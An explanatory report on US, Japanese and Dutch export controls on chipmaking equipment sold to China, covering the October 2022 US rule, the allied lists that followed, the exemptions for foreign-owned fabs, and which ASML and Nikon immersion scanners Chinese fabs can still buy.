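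The same section of the rule also restricted supplies to Chinese toolmakers. Any item subject to US export rules needed a licence if the seller knew it would be used to develop or make chipmaking equipment in China, even equipment too old to need a licence for export to China. An American company could need a licence to sell a laser or a valve to a Chinese firm building its own immersion scanner, even though BIS had not put the finished scanner on the China list.

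### The limits on "US persons"

The third provision applied to US persons, meaning American citizens, green card holders, anyone living in the United States, and American companies. From 12 October they needed a licence to ship foreign equipment to a Chinese fab above the thresholds, to help someone else ship it, or to service it there, even if the equipment had no American content. As with the end-use control, they also needed a licence for chipmaking equipment if they didn't know what the fab made. For tools matching the 3B090 descriptions, they needed a licence whatever the fab made.

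BIS used an indirect legal route to control Americans' support for advanced Chinese fabs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over Americans' activities abroad for certain purposes, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Normally this power applies only if the person knows that the work contributes to one of those purposes. BIS argued that nobody could be sure whether work in China did so, and used the rule to give public notice that supporting an advanced fab "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. After that notice, an engineer could not avoid the requirement by pointing out that the fab made phone chips.

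The effect was quick. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled employees out of China's top memory chipmaker within days, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported.

The table uses invented orders to show how the three provisions affected the different toolmakers. In these examples, none of the buyers is named on a US list, the Japanese and Dutch machines have too little controlled American content to come under US rules, and no US persons work on the first two sales.

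| Provision and example order | US toolmaker | Tokyo Electron | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry 3B090:** a void-free tungsten deposition tool for a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips | Applied Materials needs a licence, with a presumption of denial | Can ship its own version from Japan without a US licence | Sells no deposition tools |
| **End-use control:** a tool outside 3B090 for a Chinese fab making 128-layer NAND | Lam needs a licence for an etching tool, with a presumption of denial | Can ship an etching tool from Japan without a US licence | Can ship an immersion scanner from Veldhoven without a US licence |
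| **US-person limits:** supplying and servicing a foreign-made tool at the same NAND fab | Lam needs a licence even if the tool itself is outside US rules | Can send Japanese engineers, but needs a licence to send an American | Can send Dutch engineers, but needs a licence to send an American |

In the first two rows, the American company probably loses the order and Tokyo Electron is free to take it. But in August 2022 a Tokyo Electron executive told investors that the company was "very concerned" that American restrictions could stop its Chinese customers from producing chips, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. A fab that can't get American deposition and inspection tools may not need a Japanese etching machine either.

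### Why there was no immersion scanner on the list

BIS did not explain the omission. The rule left immersion scanners in an older entry, 3B991, which covers nearly all the machines that print chips, including any that use light with a wavelength shorter than 400 nm. Under that entry, exporters need a licence for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China.

Jurisdiction is probably the main reason the rule did not list immersion scanners. The American list applies only to products subject to American rules, and scanners shipped from Veldhoven usually aren't. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in October 2022 that the company had "limited U.S. technology" in its tools and could keep shipping non-EUV scanners from Europe to China, Tom's Hardware reported. No American company makes immersion scanners, so listing them would have covered very few sales,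 whereas the American companies Applied Materials and Lam sell deposition tools worldwide.

BIS could have got around this with a foreign direct product rule. It created or extended three such rules in the same document, but aimed them at advanced chips, supercomputers, and 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, mostly in computing and AI. SMIC was not one of the 28. Read literally, the third rule might cover a foreign tool if the seller knew the tool would make parts ordered by one of the 28, but it was not a general control on scanners.

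A direct claim over ASML's scanners would have overruled the Dutch government during negotiations with it. That probably played some part in the decision, although the published accounts don't show BIS weighing the option in 2022. A list entry would also have cut off the 28 nm fabs that the thresholds exempted.

There was also reason to think that restricting American tools alone would be enough for a while, because a scanner is not much use without the machines that deposit and etch the films. Experts told the New York Times that losing American equipment would probably impede China's advanced chipmaking, but that this leverage could fade as China developed its own tools. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected the rule to indirectly affect about 5% of the company's order backlog, BNN Bloomberg reported. With a backlog of more than $38 billion, that is roughly $1.9 billion of orders.

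### How far the rule reached a Dutch machine

The end-use control could apply to a whole scanner only if it came under US rules, for example because ASML shipped it from the United States or because its controlled American content exceeded the de minimis threshold. The control was more likely to affect parts. A replacement laser from ASML's subsidiary in California is an American product wherever it ends up, so sending one to a Chinese fab above the thresholds needed a licence, even if the scanner itself had arrived from Veldhoven without one.

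The US-person limits affected ASML more directly because it employs many Americans. In a memo that eeNews Europe published, ASML's US management told staff that US citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the US could not provide certain services to advanced Chinese fabs. Since ASML had not yet worked out which fabs the rule covered, it told these employees to stop shipping to, servicing or supporting all customers in China. ASML confirmed that the memo was genuine and called the step precautionary, Koc (2022) reported.

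eeNews Europe expected the loss of lithography engineers to hurt productivity significantly in Chinese fabs, which run day and night. That would be true if ASML had no one else to send. But the limits did not apply to a Dutch engineer living in the Netherlands, or to a Chinese engineer living in China, so ASML could reorganise the work. A week after the memo, ASML (2022) announced that on its initial assessment the restrictions did not change the rules for lithography equipment shipped from the Netherlands. It expected a limited direct effect on its 2023 shipments. Washington did bring some immersion scanners for a small number of advanced fabs under its own rules a year later, as ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) describes.

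### Acting before the allies

BIS began drafting the rule in spring 2022, according to GAO. During those months, the administration tried to persuade other governments, including the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans, to announce controls alongside it. The New York Times, which interviewed two dozen current and former officials and executives, found that some of those governments were reluctant to give up trade with China. American officials said that others wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation, so a US rule that applied to foreign companies spared them from imposing controls themselves.

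That argument makes sense for processors, because the new foreign direct product rules applied to foreign chipmakers. It makes much less sense for equipment, because the October 2022 rule left ASML and Tokyo Electron free to sell most of their tools. To restrict those sales, the United States had to either persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to act or extend its own rules to more foreign machines.

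Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said the bureau felt it had to issue the rule at that time on national security grounds, and he was confident that a deal with key allies would follow soon, JD Supra reported. Waiting would also have given Chinese fabs more time to stock up. BIS told GAO that it made the rule enforceable before taking public comments partly to prevent stockpiling. Only goods already in transit or on the dock were exempt, and they had a month to arrive. This precaution worked for American tools, but Chinese buyers could keep ordering immersion scanners from ASML and Nikon throughout the negotiations.

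The day before the rule's release, a US official told reporters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to a report carried by Prasashan. The official also warned that the rule could harm American technological leadership if foreign competitors didn't face similar controls. When an American toolmaker loses an order to a foreign rival, the rival gains money that the American company would have spent on its next generation of machines. The rival also gets to work with the customer on its production process, which makes the rival harder to displace later.

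Lam expected the rule to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with total revenue of about $17 billion in 2022, and Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in a single quarter. Both forecasts come from *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2022 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2022), notes on ASML's results by the investment site Statementdog. Khan's CSET brief of 2021 had put the entire Chinese equipment market at 16 nm and below at $1.1 billion. Lam's expected loss alone was larger than that, perhaps because the rule covered memory fabs as well as logic, and because China was buying more equipment by then.

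An Asia Times opinion piece took a more cynical view. It argued that until October 2022 Washington had concentrated on lithography, which American firms don't sell, and left alone half a dozen other steps in which they lead. Once its own companies were losing sales, it wanted Dutch and Japanese firms to lose them too. This view has some merit, but the order of events also helped the American case. The United States gave up sales first, in October 2022, and Khan had suggested that doing so might make the Dutch and Japanese more willing to give up some of theirs.

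Commentators disagreed about the timing. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* called the move a "risky gamble" and reported that European officials had rebuked Washington for dictating export policy. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought the administration had got the scope and timing right despite some flaws. The gamble succeeded diplomatically, since the allies agreed to join in less than four months, but American firms bore the cost alone until the new Dutch and Japanese rules took effect.

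### The exemptions for foreign-owned fabs

Some of the fabs in China above the thresholds belonged to companies from friendly countries. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other big South Korean memory maker, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, in a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. The rule allowed such owners case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, but they would still have needed licences for a constant flow of tools and parts.

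BIS quickly gave waivers to Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Samsung and SK Hynix could keep receiving controlled equipment (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), and TSMC's waiver was for one year (EMSNow, *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver*). In October 2023 BIS gave the two Korean companies a more lasting arrangement by expanding their status as validated end-users. Under this programme, which dates from 2007, the government vets a particular plant, and suppliers can then ship approved items to it without applying for a licence each time.

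On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was ending the arrangement. Its *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and noted that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not to let them add capacity or upgrade their technology. The formal notice, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), named the Samsung plant and the two SK Hynix plants and took effect on 31 December. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* counts Taiwanese-owned facilities among those affected.

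BIS expected the change to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, whereas in 2022 it had forecast only about 80 a year for all the equipment provisions together. Suppliers may not apply when they expect a refusal, which would lower the 2022 forecast, but the difference still gives a sense of how much routine trade these few plants generate.

Annual licences have replaced the exemptions. They let suppliers ship limited quantities of certain equipment and technology to the fabs, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). It is less clear how strictly BIS will apply its policy against upgrades. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, found that both companies were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. Either the licences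 allow some upgrades, or the companies are using tools that don't need a licence.

BIS has been firmer on expansion. SK Hynix wanted American tools to fill empty space at Dalian, and argued that the extra revenue would help its subsidiary Solidigm build two NAND plants in New York for about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who now oversees BIS, maintained that American tools should not be used to expand or upgrade capacity in China, although the department never formally refused the licence during those talks. According to Kwon (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박*, Reuters reported in December that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. Samsung and SK Hynix were still waiting for their 2027 licences.

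## What did the Netherlands, Japan and later US rules add?

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed with a shorter list in September. In October 2023, the United States added many of the tools Japan had already listed to its own rules. It revised those rules again in December 2024, claiming power over tools made in third countries. By mid-2025, the three lists described many of the same machines, often with identical numbers.

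The countries still treat unlisted equipment differently. An American company needs a licence to sell almost anything to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, but a Japanese or Dutch company usually needs one only if the machine itself meets a listed specification.

### The understanding of January 2023

Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington in late January 2023 for talks led by Jake Sullivan. President Biden had met both countries' prime ministers separately that month. According to The Diplomat (2023), White House spokesman John Kirby said the talks covered the "safety and security of emerging technologies" and aid to Ukraine, but would not say whether there was a deal on chip equipment.

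The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal but did not publish it. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word, because they still had details to work out. CSIS's sources confirmed two parts of the deal. The Dutch and Japanese governments would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and they would stop their companies from "backfilling", or selling China substitutes for the American tools it could no longer buy.

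Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could have defeated the US controls by backfilling, which means selling China equipment to replace what American firms could no longer supply. Before October 2022, they had little reason to spend billions of dollars competing in the categories where American firms were strongest, but a Chinese market without American competitors could have given them a reason. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

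BIS had also put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List in December 2022, while the allies were still negotiating. CSIS thought this probably helped persuade them, because SMEE would find it harder to buy foreign light sources and mirrors, and therefore harder to take the business that ASML and Nikon were giving up.

The allies wanted secrecy, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) reported significant concern among ASML's investors when the Dutch government refused to give details. The secrecy also makes Dutch policy hard to assess from outside, because the public can look up which machines need a licence but not how often officials refuse one. As CSIS pointed out, the government could switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing anything.

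### Japan's 23 categories

Japan's trade ministry, METI, published draft rules on 31 March 2023 and final rules on 23 May, which took effect on 23 July. METI's summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), lists eleven new categories of equipment for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing (heat treatment) and inspection. Japan had previously controlled ten categories of chipmaking equipment, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023).

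Some of Japan's new entries were clearly meant to prevent backfilling. One described machines for void-free tungsten or cobalt deposition in almost the same terms as BIS's October 2022 entry. (The Japanese entry's original wording appears in a later amendment, METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024).) From 23 July 2023, Tokyo Electron needed a Japanese licence to sell its own version of these machines to China.

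Japan also listed tools that the United States had not. The American entry contained only deposition machines, whereas Japan's list included, for example:

- machines for wet etching that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, which helps chipmakers to form gate-all-around transistors, the successors to the fin design; and
- machines that etch holes less than 100 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep, as makers of NAND memory do when they cut through a tall stack of cells.

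Japan's rules apply to exports to every country. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* quotes the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, as saying that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". But the procedure depends on the destination. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual approval for sales to China, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Nakagawa and colleagues mention one possible exception to individual approval, a bulk licence for repeated sales to the same established customer.

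Japan's government said its controls were meant to prevent military use. It also said it was not aligning with the American measures, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. That is hard to take literally, because the Japanese and American lists share the specifications of a tungsten tool. METI said it had considered other countries' latest controls. Japan had also consulted its allies, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) from CISTEC, a Japanese organisation for export-control specialists.

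### The Dutch order

The Dutch government could not add immersion scanners to the Wassenaar list, because Russia had made clear it would veto any changes. An EU-wide ban would have needed the consent of every member state. CSIS expected the Dutch government to use Article 4 of the EU's export control regulation, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It suggested that BIS had written so much about nuclear and hypersonic weapons partly to remind the Dutch of this option.

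The government instead chose Article 9, which lets a member state restrict goods outside the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights. The minister could impose such restrictions by order, although ASML had expected parliament would need to pass a new law.

Article 9 also suited the government's broader aims. In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said that controls on chip technology should keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other undesirable uses, avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last two aims go well beyond preventing weapons proliferation and resemble the American aim of keeping a large lead, though she named neither the United States nor China in the letter.

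The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), was published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, and took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers the best immersion scanners, three kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles (membranes that keep dust off the reticle) and the machines that make the pellicles. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology. The Dutch and Japanese both replaced the 0.35 in the Wassenaar formula with 0.25 to bring immersion scanners below the 45 nm limit. The deposition entries mainly affect ASM International, a Dutch company that specialises in building up films one layer of atoms at a time.

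An exporter has to name the destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the tool. The machine's specifications determine whether the exporter needs a licence, but whether it gets one can depend on the buyer. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) called the policy "country-neutral". When the government extended the order a year later, its announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), stressed that officials would decide case by case and that "this is not an export ban".

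The government expected 24 licence applications at first and then 20 a year, because only a few Dutch companies make such equipment.

The Netherlands and Japan did not name China in their rules, but China threatened both countries anyway. China's ambassador to the Netherlands told a Dutch newspaper that the controls "will not be without consequences". In the summer of 2023 Beijing announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Nordot described the move as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions.

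### The American revision of October 2023

BIS released its first major revision on 17 October 2023, and the equipment rules took effect a month later. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, they covered a much larger set of tools. BIS removed the year-old entry 3B090 and moved its deposition tools into the older entries for chipmaking equipment. It also added tools for etching, immersion lithography, annealing and cleaning, and for handling EUV resist and inspecting EUV masks.

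Most of the additions had been on Japan's list since July. American companies had already needed a licence to send such tools to advanced fabs in China, and now they also needed one for Chinese fabs that made only older chips. For sales to these older fabs, a Japanese etching machine could therefore need a licence some months before its American competitor did. Perhaps the governments had negotiated the specifications together and Japan published them sooner.

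BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo, which made it harder to send tools to China through another embargoed country. It brought some immersion scanners for a few advanced fabs under US law.

BIS relaxed its rules in one respect, by exempting individual Americans who worked for companies headquartered in friendly countries from most of the limits on US persons. In October 2022 ASML had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Now that the Netherlands and Japan had their own controls, BIS was willing to let their governments regulate much of what their companies did.

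The Netherlands and Japan changed their control lists in September 2024, with the Dutch changes taking effect on the 7th and the Japanese ones on the 8th. Both countries tightened their entry for machines that deposit the metal controlling a transistor's switching voltage, lowering the temperature above which the machines' source containers must be designed to work from 45 °C to 30 °C. They also adopted the same overlay limit for immersion scanners. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added scanners to the Dutch list to match this limit, while Japan dropped the less accurate ones from its list. METI said it wanted a level playing field. None of these orders mentions an agreement with the other country, but it is hard to see how the two governments could have made the same changes a day apart without one.

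### The American rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 kinds of chipmaking tool and three kinds of software. It also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor.

BIS also replaced the half-pitch test for advanced DRAM, which CXMT had reportedly found a way around. Under the new definition, a DRAM chip counts as advanced if it meets any of three conditions:

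- each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres;
- the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre; or
- it has more than 3,000 vertical connections running through it.

A chip's density is harder to dispute than its half-pitch, because anyone can calculate density from the chip's capacity and area, while a company can argue about where to measure a half-pitch.

BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, including fabs, toolmakers and investment firms. It also introduced two new foreign direct product rules. The first covers the more advanced listed tools when they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The second covers a much wider range of tools, including older ones, but applies only when the sale involves one of the listed companies that BIS gave a special mark. Under both rules, the chips inside a tool can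 be enough to bring it under American law.

For example, a South Korean toolmaker that ships its etching machines from South Korea needs an American licence to send a machine that meets the more advanced specifications to any Chinese fab. For an older model, it needs a licence to sell to a marked company but not, under these two rules, to an unmarked fab that makes 28 nm chips.

Japan and the Netherlands are exempt, so neither rule applies if a Japanese company ships the same machines from Japan. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt. Several of them host factories of the American toolmakers, so the rules stopped those companies from avoiding American controls by building their machines there.

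The exemption also gave other governments a reason to adopt similar controls, because a country that does so can ask for its companies' exports to come under its own licensing system instead of the American one. For Japan and the Netherlands, the threat of losing the exemption may matter more, but neither has to match the American end-use rules to keep selling unlisted tools.

### What has changed since December 2024

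The allies' next lists followed more quickly. The Dutch government published its additions in January 2025, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), and they took effect on 1 April. Japan's additions, set out in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), took effect on 28 May.

The most important additions were for inspection and measurement. Both countries now control machines that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers, if the machines use one of four listed technologies, such as an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better. Both also control certain tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. These tools matter particularly to fabs that use multi-patterning, which requires tighter overlay.

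Both governments also listed upgrades for immersion scanners. The Dutch rule covers equipment that raises a controlled scanner's output by at least 1%. Japan's rule also specifies the resolution and overlay the upgraded scanner must reach. Without such rules, a fab could buy a permitted machine and improve it afterwards.

Japan went further than the Netherlands elsewhere. It added:

- a type of ion implanter;
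- annealing machines that heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than two milliseconds;
- etching tools for the vertical connections in stacked chips; and
- imprint lithography, a technique sold by Canon that presses the pattern into the resist instead of projecting it.

It also listed design software for multi-patterning. Not every change made the rules stricter. Japan raised the specified thickness from 100 nm to two micrometres for machines that deposit carbon hard masks (protective films used during etching).

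In November 2025 part of the Dutch list became EU law. The European Commission added the most accurate immersion scanners, three kinds of deposition tool and EUV pellicles to the list that applies in every member state (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). The original Dutch order covered only exports from the Netherlands to places outside the EU. In principle, a company could have moved a tool to Germany and exported it from there, unless Germany had adopted the Dutch requirement. The EU list prevents this for the tools it covers. The less accurate controlled immersion scanners are still only on the Dutch national list, as are the inspection, measurement and cleaning tools.

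In September 2025, BIS extended the US Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS also replaced the standing exemptions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs with annual licences. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to bring their controls closer to US controls.

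### Which tools each country controls

The table shows when each country added tools to its lists after October 2022. "Dutch order" means the chip-equipment order of 2023 and its amendments, including entries that have since moved to the EU list. It excludes older Wassenaar entries and a separate Dutch order on other emerging technologies. Each entry covers only tools that meet particular specifications, so a date does not mean the country controls every tool in the class.

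| Tool class | United States | Japan | Dutch order | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | October 2022; more in 2023 and 2024 | July 2023; more in 2025 | September 2023; more in 2025 | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
| Etching | November 2023; more in 2024 | July 2023; more in 2025 | None | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Lithography | November 2023; more in 2024 | July 2023; imprint tools in 2025 | September 2023; more in 2024 | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
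| Coating and developing | November 2023, for EUV resist | July 2023, for EUV resist | None | Tokyo Electron, Screen |
| Cleaning | November 2023; more in 2024 | July 2023; more in 2025 | April 2025 | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam |
| Implanting and annealing | Annealing November 2023; implanting December 2024 | Annealing July 2023; implanting May 2025 | None | Applied Materials, Axcelis, Screen |
| Inspection and measurement | EUV masks November 2023; wafers December 2024 | EUV masks July 2023; wafers May 2025 | Wafers April 2025 | KLA, ASML, Applied Materials, Lasertec |
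| Parts and software | Parts October 2022; design and mask software December 2024 | Parts and tool software July 2023; design and mask software May 2025 | Parts and tool software September 2023; mask software April 2025 | The toolmakers; Zeiss for optics; Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for design software |

The gaps in the Dutch list mostly reflect what Dutch companies make. The Netherlands has no large producer of etching machines, so adding them to the list would stop few sales. Japanese toolmakers compete with American ones in most classes of equipment, so Japan needed a much longer list to keep its companies from replacing the blocked American sales.

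### The months between American and allied action

Japan's first list took effect nine and a half months after the October 2022 US rule, and the Dutch order took effect after nearly eleven months. After the December 2024 US rules, Dutch controls followed in four months and Japanese controls in nearly six.

Chinese buyers also had advance notice of the first Dutch and Japanese controls. Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls almost six months before they took effect, and Japan published its draft rules almost four months before the final rules took effect. The Dutch extension of September 2024 applied from the day after publication, so buyers had no similar chance to act beforehand.

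Chinese fabs bought heavily in these years. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon, because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. CSIS took this to mean that many tools had not yet been installed.

The allies' delay cannot explain all of this buying. According to CSIS, the three largest American toolmakers also increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, even though US rules had applied since October 2022. CSIS thinks Chinese companies were most likely buying early because they expected further controls. But the delay was particularly useful to them for lithography, because no American company had immersion scanners to sell.

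### Lists and end uses

Japanese toolmakers kept one advantage over American ones under the allied lists. If a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm chips wants an etching machine that meets none of the listed specifications, Lam still needs an American licence, but Tokyo Electron can usually ship a similar machine from Japan without a licence from either government. Japan and the EU have catch-all rules for goods that may contribute to weapons, but these don't depend on how advanced a fab's chips are.

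A list is easier to enforce than an end-use rule because a customs officer can check a machine against a specification, and a buyer can't avoid the control by ordering the machine for an older fab. But if a government listed general-purpose machines, it would also have to restrict sales to older fabs or approve thousands of ordinary transactions.

Japanese law is narrower than American law in other ways. A 2023 CSIS comparison of the two systems found that METI had no legal power over a tool once a buyer in a second country sold it on to China. The ministry could ask the exporter to promise to report such a sale, but could not punish it for breaking the promise. It also could not stop a Japanese engineer living abroad from helping a Chinese fab unless Japan amended its foreign trade law.

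These differences matter less for the most specialised equipment. CSIS acknowledged in its later market study that the allied controls did not entirely match the American ones, but thought they were important for keeping Dutch and Japanese companies from replacing the tools that American companies could no longer sell. That judgement is fair for the machines on the lists, but the January 2023 understanding solved much less of the problem for the general-purpose tools that an advanced fab also needs, because the fab can still buy many of them from Japanese suppliers.

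## Which immersion scanners can China still buy?

Since 2023, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States have adopted export rules that classify immersion scanners by accuracy. Chinese fabs can no longer buy the most accurate ones. Many can still buy mid-range models if the Dutch government grants a licence. The least accurate models need no Dutch licence for any buyer. In 2026, American politicians objected to reports that ASML would revive one of these models for China.

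### The new formula and the overlay limits

The new rules keep the old 45 nm limit on a scanner's smallest feature but lower the constant in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25:

$$\text{immersion: } \frac{193 \times 0.25}{1.35} = 36 \text{ nm} \qquad\qquad \text{dry: } \frac{193 \times 0.25}{0.93} = 52 \text{ nm}$$

The 45 nm limit now covers immersion scanners but not dry ones. To reach 45 nm, a 193 nm scanner needs a numerical aperture of at least 193 × 0.25 / 45, or 1.07. A dry scanner's numerical aperture cannot reach 1, so a better lens would not bring it under the controls.

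The new constant is also easier to defend than the old one because it is the lowest physically possible k₁. With it, the formula gives the smallest half-pitch a scanner could print in a single exposure.

The leading immersion scanners all have the same aperture, so the rules also classify them by dedicated chuck overlay. The Dutch order of June 2023 covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less (Staatscourant, 2023). In October 2023, BIS (2023) listed those scanners and added a mid-range class with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. The Netherlands added the same class in September 2024, and the Staatscourant (2024) gives the same constant of 0.25 and 45 nm limit as the American text.

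BIS said it focused on overlay because overlay affects edge placement error, the distance between where the edge of a printed shape lands and where it should be.

The overlay limits exclude some machines with very good resolution. ASML's 2007 immersion scanner could print lines about as fine as any immersion scanner on sale today, but its overlay of 4.6 nm puts it outside both classes.

Japan's entry of July 2023 also covered less accurate immersion scanners, until the government adopted the 2.40 nm limit in September 2024.

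### Who decides on each model

The Dutch licence requirement took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model. Sales continued at first because ASML held a licence to ship two of its best machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, during 2023. The Dutch government revoked part of that licence around the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* reported that ASML could no longer ship these models to Chinese clients. ASML said only that the decision affected a small number of customers in China.

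The NXT:1980i mattered more to Chinese fabs. ASML launched the version then on sale, the 1980Di, in 2015, and many of these fabs used it for both advanced and older chips. Its overlay is slightly worse than 1.50 nm, so the 2023 Dutch order did not cover it.

BIS dealt with the 1980i in October 2023 by cutting the de minimis threshold for mid-range immersion scanners from 25% to zero. But the zero threshold applied only under two conditions:

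- the buyer was going to use the scanner to develop or make advanced chips; and
- the country that exported the scanner did not have it on its own control list.

The United States claimed authority over exports of the less accurate Dutch scanners but not the most accurate ones, because the Netherlands already required a licence for those and BIS saw no need to add a second.

Most Chinese buyers could still get the 1980Di. Che reports in *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine* that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told analysts the restriction would apply to a handful of advanced fabs and not to the vast majority of his Chinese customers. In *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*, Che and Cao quote an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint who expected a "huge" effect on Chinese production of both advanced and older chips if the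 machine was "off the table".

When the Netherlands extended its list in September 2024, the second condition no longer held, so the American licence requirement ended. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) says that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

More buyers needed a licence after this change, because the American requirement had covered only advanced fabs and the Dutch one covers every buyer outside the EU. But Washington also left the decision on each sale to the Dutch government. The American exception depends on whether the exporting country lists the machine, not on whether it refuses the sale. If the Dutch government licensed a 1980i for a Chinese fab making 7 nm chips, BIS could not use the zero threshold to block it.

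Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* concludes instead from these events that Washington is willing to act alone when diplomacy fails. Both readings are fair, because the American rule probably helped push the Dutch into listing the 1980i, and listing it gave the Dutch back control of the licences.

The table covers machines shipped from the Netherlands or Japan. ASML adds letters for different versions of a model, so the 1980i includes the 1980Di and the newer 1980Fi.

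| Scanner | Dedicated chuck overlay | Who licenses sales to China, and since when | Which Chinese buyers can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i and later | 1.50 nm or less | Netherlands, 1 September 2023 | Probably none |
| ASML NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | United States, 17 November 2023, for advanced fabs only; Netherlands, 7 September 2024, for all buyers | Most, with a Dutch licence; not certain named companies |
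| ASML NXT:1970i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Same as the 1980i | Same as the 1980i |
| ASML NXT:1965i | Apparently above 2.40 nm | Nobody | Any, if ASML sells it |
| Nikon immersion scanners within the limit | 2.40 nm or less | Japan, 23 July 2023 | Those that Japan approves, normally sale by sale |
| Nikon immersion scanners outside the limit | Above 2.40 nm | Japan, 23 July 2023 to 7 September 2024; nobody since | Any |
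| Dry DUV scanners | Any | Nobody | Any |

The last column is the least certain, because neither government publishes its licensing decisions. CNAS says the best immersion scanners are banned for all of China and the less advanced ones only for specific companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that the Netherlands and Japan restrict some tools depending on the buyer.

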